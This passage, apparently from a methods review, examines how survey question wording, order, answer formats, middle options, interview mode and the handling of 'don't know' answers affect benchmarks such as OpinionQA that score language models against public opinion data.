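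Silber and colleagues also found that countries' relative positions were fairly robust, with a correlation of 0.90 between their support for the speech with and without the word "freedom". Schuman and Presser (1977), however, found in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* that some kinds of wording change, including changes in a word's tone, altered how strongly answers correlated with education, while others mostly changed the totals. A result such as "this model is closer to graduates than to people who left school early" could therefore depend on the wording, even when all the human answers come from one version of the question.

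### Earlier questions change later answers

The questions that come before an item can matter as much as its own wording. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in news reporters from communist countries. Only 37% said yes, compared with 73% of those first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Having asked for access for American reporters, people found it hard to refuse the same to communist ones. Silber and colleagues describe a 2014 project that repeated the experiment in 36 samples. The effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples, but it was clear in the combined data.

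Pew's own experiments found smaller effects. In December 2008, 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% among those who had just rated President George W. Bush. Answers to the question about Bush were nearly the same whichever question came first. In 2003, 37% supported legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the same rights as married couples, compared with 45% of people who had just answered a question about same-sex marriage. Some people who opposed same-sex marriage may have seen the agreements as a compromise.

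Earlier questions can also make people's answers to later ones more similar to their earlier answers. In November 2008, 66% said that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, who had just won the presidency. The figure was 81% among people who were first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans.

Pew can't prevent order effects, so it often shuffles the questions in a list separately for each respondent. Each question then appears equally often in every position. The published percentage for a question is an average over these orders, and few respondents saw that question first.

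### What a prompt leaves out

A language model that gets one question at a time has none of this context. Suppose a benchmark takes its target from the people who had just rated Bush, 88% of whom were dissatisfied, and gives the model only the question about the country. A model that answered exactly as the public does without the earlier question would put 78% on "dissatisfied" and score 0.90 instead of 1.

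Santurkar and colleagues removed this kind of context when they edited survey questions for OpinionQA. One list asked how much various things affect people's happiness, and OpinionQA splits it into separate questions about money, exercise and so on. A person who sees money and exercise together can decide that money matters more and answer accordingly, but the model is given only one of them. Similarly, Pew's respondents judged easy access to guns alongside other possible causes of gun violence, while the model is asked about it alone. The rewritten questions are clear, but the human percentages still come from the original lists. OpinionQA contains no human answers to the rewritten questions, so the size of the resulting error is unknown. Pew's order experiments suggest that it could be anywhere from zero to 15 points for an individual item.

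The OpinionQA team dropped questions that quoted the respondent's previous answer and asked for the reason behind it. This was the only practical choice because the model gets each question on its own, but it removed items about why people hold their views. A model could therefore match the public's conclusions in OpinionQA and have quite different reasons for them.

Some of the remaining questions make sense only to certain people. Examples in OpinionQA include how many of the guns in your home are kept loaded, how far you trust your spouse or partner to handle money responsibly, and how often digital assistants respond accurately when you use them. Earlier questions in a survey can establish who has a gun at home or lives with a partner. The answers then describe those people rather than all adults, but the prompt given to the model doesn't mention this. It's also hard to say what a model's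 answer means when the question assumes a gun or a spouse that the model doesn't have. When simulating survey respondents, the solution is to state in the prompt who answered the question. It is probably better to leave such questions out when measuring a model's own leanings.

### Whether models shift as people do

A model might still be a good stand-in for the public if changes in wording shifted its answers in the same way they shift people's. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. The team built 2,578 pairs of questions from OpinionQA, each with an original and an altered version. Earlier research had found that some of the alterations, such as swapping "allow" for "forbid" or reversing the order of the options, shift people's answers, while others, such as typos and scrambled letters, do not. The team collected 50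 answers to every question from each of nine models, seven based on Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5.

None of the nine models shifted in the same direction as people on all five kinds of question change that affect people's answers, and all nine reacted to misspellings that people ignore. The largest base version of Llama 2 was the most human-like. The chat versions of Llama 2, which were further trained on human feedback, mostly reacted less than the base models to the changes that sway people, but more to the misspellings. A model's closeness to human opinion distributions did not indicate whether it reacted to rewording as people do, so a high alignment score on one wording is weak evidence that the model would do well on another.

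The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about models in this comparison, because no people answered the altered questions. The team had to assume that people's answers would shift in the same direction as in earlier experiments. Sometimes they don't, as the 1989 question about a communist's speech shows. Some of the 40 forbid/allow pairs also changed more than the verb. One version of a question about voting describes it as "a privilege that comes with responsibilities", and the other as "a fundamental right". On the forbid/allow pairs, the three base Llama 2 models moved far in the opposite direction from the one assumed for people, and such differences in meaning may partly explain why.

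All nine models were superseded long ago, so their trouble with typos is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. But the same test is easy to run on a current model, and the GSS spending questions provide human answers to both versions from random parts of one sample, which Tjuatja and colleagues lacked. If a model predicts survey answers well, its answers should shift by about 44 points between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" and hardly at all between "foreign aid" and "assistance to other countries". The welfare result is so well known that a model may have learned it from a textbook, so the pairs on big cities and crime are probably a better test.

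### Using more than one wording

When wording affects people's answers, it is better to give the model each wording separately, compare each answer with the human answers to that wording, and report the lowest and highest scores along with the average. Averaging the human answers to the two questions about spending on the poor in 2014 would give a target in which about 30% say "too much", which matches the answers to neither question. A claim that a model is closer to Democrats than to Republicans should hold for every wording tested, because a result that holds for only one wording applies only to that question.

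Finding existing alternative wordings is easier than writing new ones. Pew often gives two versions of a question to random halves of its sample, and its toplines contain the exact wording and order of the questions in each survey. Where only one version exists, the GSS table gives a rough idea of how much the wording could affect the results. Rewording a question typically changes the share of people who choose a given answer by a few percentage points, but occasionally changes it by 20 or more, and the data file doesn't mark the questions where this happens.

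Keeping the original context is harder. The model would have to answer the earlier questions first, with its answers left in the prompt, and a researcher would have to repeat this many times with the lists in different orders, so that each run resembles one respondent. This takes far more computation than reading the probabilities of a few letters once. To use less computation, a researcher could do this for a small sample of items and see how much the scores change. Giving the rewritten, standalone questions to a new random sample of people would measure the error directly.

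### The questions that pollsters choose

Using several wordings per issue doesn't help when no survey covers the issue. Pew's staff look for topics in current events, at home and abroad, that they expect to matter to ordinary people, policymakers and journalists. They also repeat older questions to follow trends. This approach is sensible for an organization that informs public debate, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of the things people have opinions about.

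Santurkar and colleagues then made their own selection of 15 surveys. One was almost entirely about guns, so OpinionQA has 73 questions on guns, compared with 155 on attitudes to gender, 19 on immigration, and 4 each on abortion and the justice system. The alignment score is an average over questions, so guns count about 18 times as much as the justice system. A model's answers on abortion could move closer to the public's with little effect on its overall score.

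One remedy is to average within each topic first and then across topics. Santurkar and colleagues did this when they looked for the group that a model matched best across topics, but not for the main score. This method gives abortion the same influence as guns, but the abortion result then depends on the wording of just four questions. Equal weighting is also an editorial decision, because someone has to decide whether drones and voice assistants are separate topics or parts of a larger one. No weighting can show how far a model is from the public on a subject the surveys left out.

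## Answer formats: forced choices, middle positions, scales and interview mode

Surveys leave out possible answers as well as topics. A person answering a closed question has to fit their opinion into the options offered, and a language model gets the same options labelled with letters. Changing the options can change the target for the model, even when the question stays the same.

### Choosing from a list

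After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. Some answered in their own words, while others heard a list of five issues but could still name a different one. Of those who heard the list, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of those who heard the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who answered in their own words.

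The list may have reminded people of an issue that had mattered to them, or they may have dropped their own answer for a listed one that was close enough. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the 58% partly reflects which other four issues Pew listed.

Answers also depend on how broadly an option is defined. In January 2002, Pew asked whether domestic or foreign policy should matter more to President Bush, and 52% said domestic and 34% foreign. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which is only one part of foreign policy, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% the war on terrorism.

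The order of the options also affects answers. People tend to favor the first options when they read a question on a screen and the last ones when they hear it over the telephone, so Pew often shuffles the options. It usually keeps scales such as "excellent" to "poor" in order, because the order helps people answer, but it sometimes reverses them for half the sample. A benchmark may show the model only one order. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with shuffled options and found only small changes in the scores and the same overall trends. But Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found large order effects in all three of the small models they tested. An easy precaution is to show the model the same mix of orders that people saw and average the results.

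### Ticking boxes or answering one by one

When a question allows several answers, a survey can ask people to select all that apply from a list, or it can ask for a yes or no on every entry, which pollsters call forced choice. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, compared the two in a Pew experiment with 4,581 American adults. A random half saw lists of unpleasant events and ticked those that had happened to them or their family. The other half answered yes or no for each event.

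Respondents reported each of the 12 events more often in the forced-choice version than on the list, by 8 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, which 52% reported under forced choice and 36% on the list. For losing a job and struggling to find another, the figures were 63% and 51%. The ranking of the events was almost the same in both versions.

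Lau and Kennedy argue that the higher figures are more accurate, because people rarely invent a bankruptcy or a course of addiction treatment, but they may hide one, or skim a list and miss it. This reasoning works for events but is much weaker for opinions. In an earlier Pew experiment about personal traits, 78% of people said "Honor and duty are my core values" described them well when they had to answer yes or no, but only 44% selected it from a list, and neither figure is clearly the true one. Lau and Kennedy don't know why the gap was so large, though they note that vague attitudes are generally more sensitive to format than concrete events. The statement is also flattering, so saying no to it may be harder than leaving a box empty.

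That earlier experiment was part of wave 29 of the American Trends Panel, one of the 15 surveys behind OpinionQA. OpinionQA's method assumes that each person gives exactly one answer to a question, which is true of forced-choice questions but not of lists where people can tick several boxes. Pew now uses forced choice whenever possible, so anyone comparing old and new Pew data should check whether the format changed.

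The two formats also matter when models stand in for people. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave models select-all questions from real surveys and short demographic descriptions of up to 500 imaginary respondents. In one version the model ticked options for each respondent, and in the other it gave a probability for every option. The main comparison combined three surveys and several models, giving 128 pairs of a model and an option. In 66 of these pairs, the model ticked the option for none of the imaginary respondents. For example, two of five models ticked a visit to an emergency room for nobody, although 22.1% of real respondents had visited one.

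Asking for probabilities left no option at zero. In the two surveys that let people tick as many options as they liked, it also reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points. In Pew's experiment, the format changed people's own answers by a similar amount, 8 points. But the human figures in Doudkin's comparison came from people ticking boxes in a list, and might well have been higher if people had answered option by option. Which method looks most accurate could therefore depend on the format the human respondents got.

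### Agreeing with a statement

Many surveys present a statement and ask whether people agree. Some respondents tend to agree regardless of the statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. According to Pew Research Center, this tendency is stronger among less educated or less informed people and when an interviewer is present.

Suppose one person in five agrees with any statement, and everyone else is evenly split between two opposite statements. Then 60% agree with the first statement (the 20% who always agree plus half of the other 80%), and 60% also agree with the second. If the survey used only one of the statements, the target would show a clear majority for it.

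Acquiescence has a worse effect on comparisons between groups. If two in five people who left school early agree with anything and no graduates do, 70% of the first group and 50% of the second will agree with a statement on which both groups are actually evenly split. If the survey used the opposite statement, the same percentages would agree, and the first group would seem to lean the other way. Like guessing, acquiescence can therefore put false differences between groups into the targets.

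Pew recommends asking people to choose between the two statements instead. When it tried this on one of its regular questions about values, both the overall result and the pattern of answers by education were very different. Answer labels that repeat the content of the question also help. In the experiment on unpleasant events, the options were "Yes, has happened to me" and "No, has not happened to me" rather than just "yes" and "no".

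Someone with only the published data can't remove acquiescence from a single agree-disagree item. If a survey includes a pair of statements worded in opposite directions, averaging the share who agree with one and the share who disagree with the other cancels the error in the example above, because (60% + 40%) / 2 is 50%. Without such pairs, it is safer to leave agree-disagree items out of comparisons between educational groups.

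### What people mean by "neither"

A scale with an even number of options forces everybody to take a side. Adding a middle option lets neutral people say so, but some people who aren't neutral choose it too. In experiments from the 1970s, Schuman and Presser offered half of their respondents a middle position, such as "the right amount" on a question about foreign aid. More people chose the middle position when it was offered, but the balance between the other answers hardly changed. Some later studies found changes in that balance.

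Such experiments can't show whether people who choose the middle are neutral, have no opinion, or lean one way but want to save effort. "The right amount" is at least a position, whereas "neither agree nor disagree" is also literally true of someone who has never thought about the matter.

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, tested this by asking people what they had meant by their answers. In 2008, interviewers visited 3,113 people across Britain and asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random. The questions were about satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of Britain leading in nanotechnology, and whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) food outweigh its dangers. Each question had five options, with a "neither" option in the middle. People could say "don't know", but the card listing the options didn't include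 it.

Anyone who chose "neither" then got a follow-up question with three options: they didn't really have an opinion, they had one that was right in the middle, or neither of these. The interviewers asked people who picked the last option to explain in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations. These are the final results for the people who had chosen "neither":

| | No opinion | Neutral opinion | Unclear |
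|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| GM food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Among people with no opinion on the European Commission, about 45% of those who hid this at first said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with about 30% of those who said "don't know" straight away. Sturgis and colleagues attribute this to embarrassment, since people who follow politics feel they ought to have a view. If laziness were the main reason, we would expect the opposite pattern. In a second survey, printing "don't know" on the card did not reduce the number of people who hid their lack of opinion.

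Excluding people whose "neither" meant no opinion or was unclear can change a target a great deal. On the European Commission, 282 of the 735 people who gave an answer other than "don't know" were dissatisfied, or 38%. The exclusion leaves 479 people, and the same 282 make up 59% of them. A model that matched the recorded answers perfectly would have an alignment score of only about 0.90 with the people who had a view.

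The percentages shouldn't be applied to other surveys. Sturgis and colleagues chose subjects that few people think about, and they expect fewer hidden cases of no opinion on familiar ones. Their respondents were also interviewed in person. If embarrassment is the cause, people may admit more readily on a website that they have no opinion, though the study didn't test this. Some people who said "I don't really have an opinion" may also have had a weak opinion rather than none.

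In an earlier study, Neil Malhotra and colleagues concluded that people who choose the middle belong there. They asked these people which way they leaned, and using those leanings did not make the answers better predictors of related measures. But they didn't offer "no opinion" as an explanation, so the two findings are compatible. Many people in the middle may have neither a hidden leaning nor a neutral view.

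Sturgis and colleagues would keep the middle option, because some people really are neutral, but would follow it up or label it more clearly. Someone building a target from old data can't do either, but they can compute the target with and without the "neither" answers and check whether the conclusion about the model changes. For the European Commission question, dissatisfaction would be 38% with those answers and 67% without them, a range that includes the 59% from the follow-up. Many surveys offer a middle option, including the General Social Survey (GSS) and the World Values Survey.

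### Turning options into numbers

A distance that accounts for the order of the options needs a number for each one. OpinionQA normally numbers them in the order Pew printed them, but gives a middle option that comes last a value between the others. For example, Santurkar and colleagues place "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" at 1, 2 and 1.5.

Suppose one public is evenly split between "very good" and "very bad", while everybody in another says "neither". Every answer has to move by 0.5 to turn one set of answers into the other, so the distance is 0.5. The formula printed in the paper divides this by the number of options minus one, which is 2, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. But the two ends of this scale are only 1 apart, so dividing by the largest possible distance would give a score of 0.5.

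The paper describes the number of options minus one as the largest possible distance, which is true of the usual numbering but not of this exception. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which uses OpinionQA to adapt models to groups, repeats the description. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) avoids the problem by dividing by the greatest distance between any two answers, and *ChronoCulture* (2026), a benchmark of cultural knowledge across time, avoids it by dividing by the distance between the ends of the scale. The table compares these methods with total variation, which ignores order and measures the share of answers that would have to change.

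| Publics compared | Printed OpinionQA formula | Divided by the real maximum | Order ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half "very good" and half "very bad"; all "neither" | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All "very good"; all "neither" | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All "very good"; all "very bad" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Under the printed formula, even total disagreement scores 0.50. This halves the difference between two models' scores on a single question without changing which model is closer to the public. Three-option questions of this kind therefore count half as much in the average as they should. Anyone who reuses OpinionQA's released code should check which divisor it applies before comparing its scores with another benchmark's.

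Where the middle option is listed also matters. OpinionQA has a question on the decline of organized religion with "neither good nor bad" in the middle of five options, and one on economic conditions with "neither helping nor hurting" at the end. In the first layout, "neither" is a full step from the mildest answer on each side. In the second, with two options for each side, it would be half a step away. A shift from a mild answer to "neither" would therefore count twice as much against a model in the first layout as in the second.

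All of this assumes that "neither" belongs halfway between the extremes. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the distance calculation because it was unclear where they belonged on the scale. The same problem applies to any "neither" that means "I have no opinion".

Some answer options have no natural order. Merzlyakova and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are clearly ordered. Numbering the options in the rest makes some wrong answers count as nearly right for no good reason, except when there are only two options, where order makes no difference. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the Jensen-Shannon distance for the others. This is sensible, but someone still has to sort the questions into the two types, and scores from the two distances aren't comparable.

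### Speaking to an interviewer

People may answer differently when an interviewer is listening. In Pew Research Center's *Methods can matter* (2015), two random groups from the American Trends Panel answered the same 60 questions, one by telephone with an interviewer and the other on the web. Using the same panel for both groups separates the effect of interview mode from differences in who takes part in telephone and web surveys. Pew reports that the answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, with a median of 5.

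Answers to some sensitive questions changed much more with the interview mode. ICMA's *social desirability bias and mode effect*, a summary from an association of local government managers, gives two examples. Satisfaction with family life was 18 points higher on the telephone, and the share who said that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination was 14 points higher. Both differences fit the idea that people want to make a good impression on the interviewer. Admitting to an unhappy family is embarrassing, and people may worry that they will sound prejudiced if they deny that there is discrimination.

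Washington Examiner's *Poll wars* reports that, according to Pew, the experiment could not show which mode was more accurate. Web answers about family life are probably closer to what people think, because people have less reason to pretend on a screen. Answers about discrimination are harder to judge, because a person who answers carelessly on a screen might think harder when talking to someone.

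For a question with two options, a shift of 5 percentage points in the human answers changes a model's alignment score by up to 0.05, and a shift of 18 points by up to 0.18. OpinionQA avoids most of this inconsistency because all its surveys come from one panel, in a period when the panel answered online. Projects that combine sources can't rely on a single mode. SubPOP, for example, trains on American Trends Panel data and tests on the GSS, which for most of its history interviewed people mainly in person. Even a model that had learned the web answers perfectly could therefore make some errors on the GSS because of the change of mode. In surveys abroad, fear of the authorities can add to the effect of an interviewer.

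Interview mode also affects whether people can give a middle answer. On the telephone, they can volunteer "neither" or "don't know" even when the interviewer hasn't offered it, but on the web they can choose only what is on the screen. When Pew moved its American surveys from telephone to web, between about 2014 and 2020, trends that relied on volunteered answers shifted more than most others, as did those on sensitive topics such as personal finances and religious attendance. A later survey may therefore show a smaller middle group only because people could no longer answer "neither".

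### From fixed options to free text

People who talk to an assistant rarely give it four lettered options, and a model's choice among options may not predict what it writes freely. Merzlyakova and colleagues cite work by Paul Röttger and colleagues from 2024, among others, that found different judgments in the two settings. The models of that time are now obsolete, so Merzlyakova and colleagues' own test, published in August 2026, is more useful, although it covers only three small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

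The team presented 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA in three ways. The models picked a lettered option, rated their agreement with a statement made from each option, or answered freely. A fourth model sorted the free answers into Pew's original categories. The team then compared each set of answers with the weighted human percentages.

The ranking of the models depended on the format. Mistral 7B was closest to the public when it picked letters or wrote freely, and furthest away when it rated statements. Gemma 12B showed the reverse. The agreement ratings matched people best overall, partly because rescaling ratings into percentages tends to produce spread-out distributions, which usually score well whether or not the model captures anything about public opinion. For example, if a model rates three options at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 50%, 31% and 19%.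 This looks like a divided public, although the same model might pick the first option every time if it had to choose.

For two of the three models, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and the public's was similar for letter answers and free-text answers. This is mildly reassuring for benchmarks like OpinionQA, but two sets of answers can be equally far from the public's and still differ from each other.

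A second part of the study, which gives a stronger reason for caution, used 360 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes in which half of the questions can't be answered from the information given. On those, Mistral correctly answered that the answer was unknown 63.5% of the time when it picked letters and 97.5% of the time when it wrote freely. Switching to free writing moved it from the most biased of the three models to the least. Some of the change may come from the sorting model, which could have classified vague replies as "unknown". But if a model gives a definite answer when it has to choose a letter and declines to give one in conversation, its distribution over the letters describes behavior that its users seldom see.

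Sorting free text into survey categories, as *Emulate or Estimate?* also does, frees the model from a fixed list of answers, but the survey respondents it is compared with still chose from one. On Pew's election question, a model that exactly matched what people said in their own words would name the economy 35% of the time and something not on the list 43% of the time. Among people who heard the list, those figures were 58% and 8%. Scored against that group, the model would look badly wrong, because about 35 of every 100 answers would have to change to match.

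A model's free-text answers can be compared fairly only with people's free-text answers, sorted into categories by the same method. Pew asks some open-ended questions, so a small set of human answers could be assembled for this comparison. The set would be imperfect because people skip open-ended questions more often than closed-ended ones (Pew Research Center, *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*) and because sorting adds errors. For most OpinionQA questions, however, only closed-ended answers exist.

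## Handling "don't know", refusals and skipped questions

People skip closed questions too, though less often than open-ended ones. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults about artificial intelligence. When asked an open-ended question about what type of AI first came to mind, 8% gave no answer, compared with at most 2% on any closed question. But 6% to 19% chose "not sure" on the closed opinion questions that offered it.

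How a researcher handles people who say "don't know", refuse or skip a question can change the target a great deal. When asked about the pace of AI, 63% of respondents said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the "too quickly" share to 75%.

### How surveys code a missing answer

A person may give no answer because they have no opinion, don't understand the question, are torn, would rather not say, or missed the question while scrolling. Sometimes the survey never asked them. Data files record these cases in different ways:

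| What happened | American Trends Panel (ATP) | World Values Survey (WVS) |
|---|---|---|
| The person says they don't know | 98, on the telephone only | −1 |
| The person refuses or gives no answer | 99 | −2 |
| The question doesn't apply to the person | Empty cell | −3 |
| The survey didn't ask the question in that country | Does not arise | −4 |
| The answer is missing for some other reason | Empty cell | −5 |

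The ATP codes come from the questionnaire for the AI survey, in which Pew Research Center (2026) tells telephone interviewers not to read "don't know" aloud. Web respondents who leave a question blank get a 99, whatever the reason. Pew then combines the codes for "don't know" and refusal for analysis, so it is no longer possible to tell, even for telephone respondents, who didn't know and who refused. Where Pew offers "not sure", however, web respondents see it on the screen, telephone interviewers read it out, and Pew treats it as an ordinary answer in the data file.

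OpinionQA's surveys all took place online, so its "Refused" label means that the respondent left the question blank. The data can't show whether they meant to refuse.

The WVS codes "don't know" and "no answer" separately, which is more informative than combining them, but its negative codes are easy to mishandle. If nine people answer 8 on a ten-point scale and a tenth doesn't know, an analyst who forgets to remove the −1 for "don't know" gets an average of 7.1 instead of 8. The −4 code needs the most care because it marks a question that a country's survey left out, so it isn't evidence of what people there think.

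Questions that a survey deliberately didn't ask someone should be handled separately. Pew asked only chatbot users whether they use chatbots to get medical advice, and 42% said yes. Among all adults, the figure is 20%, because about half don't use chatbots. Either figure could be a target, but the prompt has to describe the same group of people. Pew also asked a random half of its sample about using Claude and the other half about using Gemini. Because the split was random, the missing answers don't bias the results.

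### Removing the answers or keeping them

OpinionQA leaves refusals out of the alignment score, and Santurkar and colleagues reported them separately. Across all the questions, people refused about 1.5% of the time. The four base models gave "refused" a probability of 13% to 21%, not far from the 20% expected from a uniform guess among five options. The three larger OpenAI models tuned on human feedback gave it about 2% to 4%.

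The results don't show that the tuned models refuse about as readily as people do. The prompts gave the models "refused" as a lettered option, while people had to refuse by moving on without clicking anything. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer also leaves little for any other option, including "refused".

Removing refusals still leaves some answers that express doubt. One OpinionQA question asks whether it is acceptable for a white person to darken their skin for a Halloween costume. The options run from "always acceptable" to "never acceptable", followed by "not sure" and "refused". OpinionQA's rule for a hedging option in last place would put "not sure" at 2.5, halfway between "sometimes" and "rarely". Without that rule it would be 5, one step beyond "never", and neither number makes sense for someone who doesn't know.

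In GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues let the model choose "DK/Refused" or "don't know" on many questions but not on others, such as one asking whether banning Muslim women's head scarves in public places is a good idea or a bad idea. This makes the questions hard to compare. The model's situation also differs from that of the people surveyed. The WVS, for example, tells its interviewers to record "don't know" but not to read it out, so people have to volunteer an answer that the model sees in print.

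Keeping "don't know" in the distribution also affects comparisons between countries. If people who take a side split 60 to 40 in two countries, a model could match that split in both but never pick "don't know". GlobalOpinionQA's similarity score (using base-2 logarithms) would be 0.84 for the first country if 5% of people there say they don't know, and 0.59 for the second if 30% do. The model would seem much closer to the first public, although the two publics differ only in how many people took a side.

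The score counts only the model's letter choice, so it can also miss the model's reluctance to answer. When asked how satisfied it was with democracy in "our country", Anthropic's model chose "somewhat satisfied" and then wrote that it was an AI and didn't really have opinions on the matter.

### What each choice does to the numbers

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about a new law. Of these, 420 support it, 280 oppose it and 300 say they don't know.

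| Treatment of the 300 | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 60% | 40% | |
| Keep them as a separate answer | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| Assume they would split one to two | 52% | 48% | |
| Assume nothing about them | 42% to 72% | 28% to 58% | |

The third row counts 100 of the 300 as supporters of the law and 200 as opponents. The last row covers every possibility, from all 300 opposing the law to all 300 supporting it. The economist Charles Manski is the best-known advocate of reporting such bounds, which are wide but don't depend on guessing what the 300 think.

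The general formula is short. Let $m$ be the share of people without an answer, $p$ the support among those who answered, and $q$ the support that the others would express if they took a side. Support among everyone is then

$$s = (1-m)\,p + m\,q$$

Leaving out the missing people gives $p$, which is wrong by $p - s = m(p-q)$. In the example, this is 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.33), or 8 percentage points. The error is small if few people are missing or if the missing people would have answered much like the others. We can calculate $m$ from the survey data, but not $q$.

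The same reasoning limits the error in an alignment score. On a scale with *N* options, a missing person's answer could be at most *N* − 1 steps from where the remaining answers put them, and the score divides by *N* − 1. Leaving out a share $m$ of the people therefore can't change a question's score by more than $m$. Refusals at 1.5% can shift OpinionQA's average score by at most about 0.015, and probably by much less. On a question where 16% are "not sure", the score could be off by up to 0.16.

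This assumes that the people with missing answers have a view. If they have none, $q$ doesn't describe anything, and it is accurate to say that 42% support the law, 28% oppose it and 30% have no view.

### Whose views disappear

The political scientist Adam Berinsky has studied what people who say "don't know" would probably answer. He modelled whether a person answers together with which answer they give, allowing for unmeasured factors that affect both. On questions about school integration, he concluded that many people who said "don't know" opposed it but didn't want to sound prejudiced, so polls that ignored them overstated support for integration.

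Berinsky checked the method on the 1989 election for mayor of New York City, in which polls had overstated the lead of David Dinkins, the Black candidate. His corrected figures were closer to the result than the original poll figures. This is good evidence because an election shows what many of the undecided finally did, but it's only one election. The correction also depends on assumptions about the hidden reasons, and the survey data can't confirm those assumptions.

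On welfare policy, Berinsky found an error in the other direction. People with less money and education were more likely to say "don't know", and their circumstances would also lead them to favor more government help, so removing them understated support for it. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every question. It's also less clear here that the people who said "don't know" were hiding an opinion. Some may not have formed the opinion that their interests suggest, and a target that counts them as holding it describes a better-informed public than the one Pew or the WVS interviewed.

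Removing people who answer "don't know" can distort the target even if none of them is hiding a view. Suppose a sample has 500 graduates and 500 people who left school early, and 10% of the graduates and 40% of the early leavers answer "don't know". Removing them leaves 450 graduates and 300 early leavers, so graduates make up 60% of the target instead of 50%. If 70% of the remaining graduates and 40% of the remaining early leavers support a policy, the target shows 58% support. Weighting the two groups back to their original sizes lowers this to 55%. Researchers who have the respondent files can easily make this correction, and they should when "don't know" rates differ greatly between groups.

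### Whether to offer "no opinion" at all

Many more people say they don't know when a survey makes it easy to do so. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. No such act existed, yet about a third gave an opinion. When the interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion, that share fell to about a tenth or less. In 1995, *The Washington Post* asked a national sample about the same imaginary act, and 43% gave an opinion.

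These experiments are the best argument for offering a "don't know" option. If a researcher built a target from the Cincinnati answers and removed the "don't know" group, the percentages for and against repealing a nonexistent law would add up to 100%. A model would then have no way to answer correctly that the law did not exist.

But the people who answered may not have been picking at random. Schuman and Presser ran similar experiments on real but obscure bills, and concluded that people guess what a bill is about from its name and then give a sensible opinion based on that guess. Someone who supports a "Monetary Control Bill", for example, may be expressing a real desire for the government to fight inflation, though not an attitude to the bill itself.

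The case against offering a "no opinion" option comes from Krosnick's work on satisficing. People who do have a view may choose the option to avoid the work of thinking. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and his co-authors examined nine experiments from three household surveys. People with less education chose the option most often, as did people who put little effort into the interview. It was also more common late in the questionnaire, when people were presumably tired, and among people who answered in secret rather than aloud.

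Krosnick and colleagues also tested whether offering the option makes the remaining answers more consistent over time, as it should if it filters out people who would otherwise guess. Answers were no less consistent when the option was left out, and no less responsive to a deliberate change in the question. They concluded that offering it may lose some meaningful opinions without improving the rest. McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, had tested the same idea in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio, and likewise found no clear gain in reliability from asking first whether people had an opinion.

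Consistency is an imperfect test, though. Someone who always distrusts the government could oppose the Public Affairs Act in every interview and still know nothing about it. The 2002 experiments are also old, using face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990, as *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) points out. The paper argues for reassessing the view that "don't know" mainly invites people to be lazy, but accepts that it does so on certain issues.

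Both sides are probably right about different questions. Most people have a view on a familiar subject such as abortion, and offering "not sure" will lose some of those views. Forcing a choice on an obscure bill mostly produces guesses about what the bill contains. Researchers working with old data can't change the design, but they can prefer questions that offered "not sure" when the subject is remote from most people's lives. If a question on such a subject didn't offer that option, a 2% rate of missing answers doesn't show that 98% had a view.

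### Models that always have an answer

Language models that simulate survey respondents seem to give neutral answers too rarely. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict the answers of 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, using six facts about each person, such as age, education and party. Asked whether vaccines are safe, 26% of the people neither agreed nor disagreed. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%.

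The models didn't avoid middle options in general. On confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, they put between 56% and 86% of people in the middle category, compared with 38% of real respondents, but that category meant moderate confidence, which is a definite view. Huang and Lee therefore suspect that some people used "neither agree nor disagree" to mean "I don't know", as many did in the British study of "neither" answers, and that the models inferred a position for everyone. They came to this explanation after seeing the results, and note that fewer people may have lacked a view on vaccine safety because it was so widely discussed in 2022. The explanation is consistent with a Pew test in which synthetic respondents chose "not sure" about a quarter as often as people did.

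Benchmarks that remove "don't know" answers before scoring can't detect when a model wrongly gives every simulated respondent an opinion. Such a model could score perfectly on the answers that remain.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

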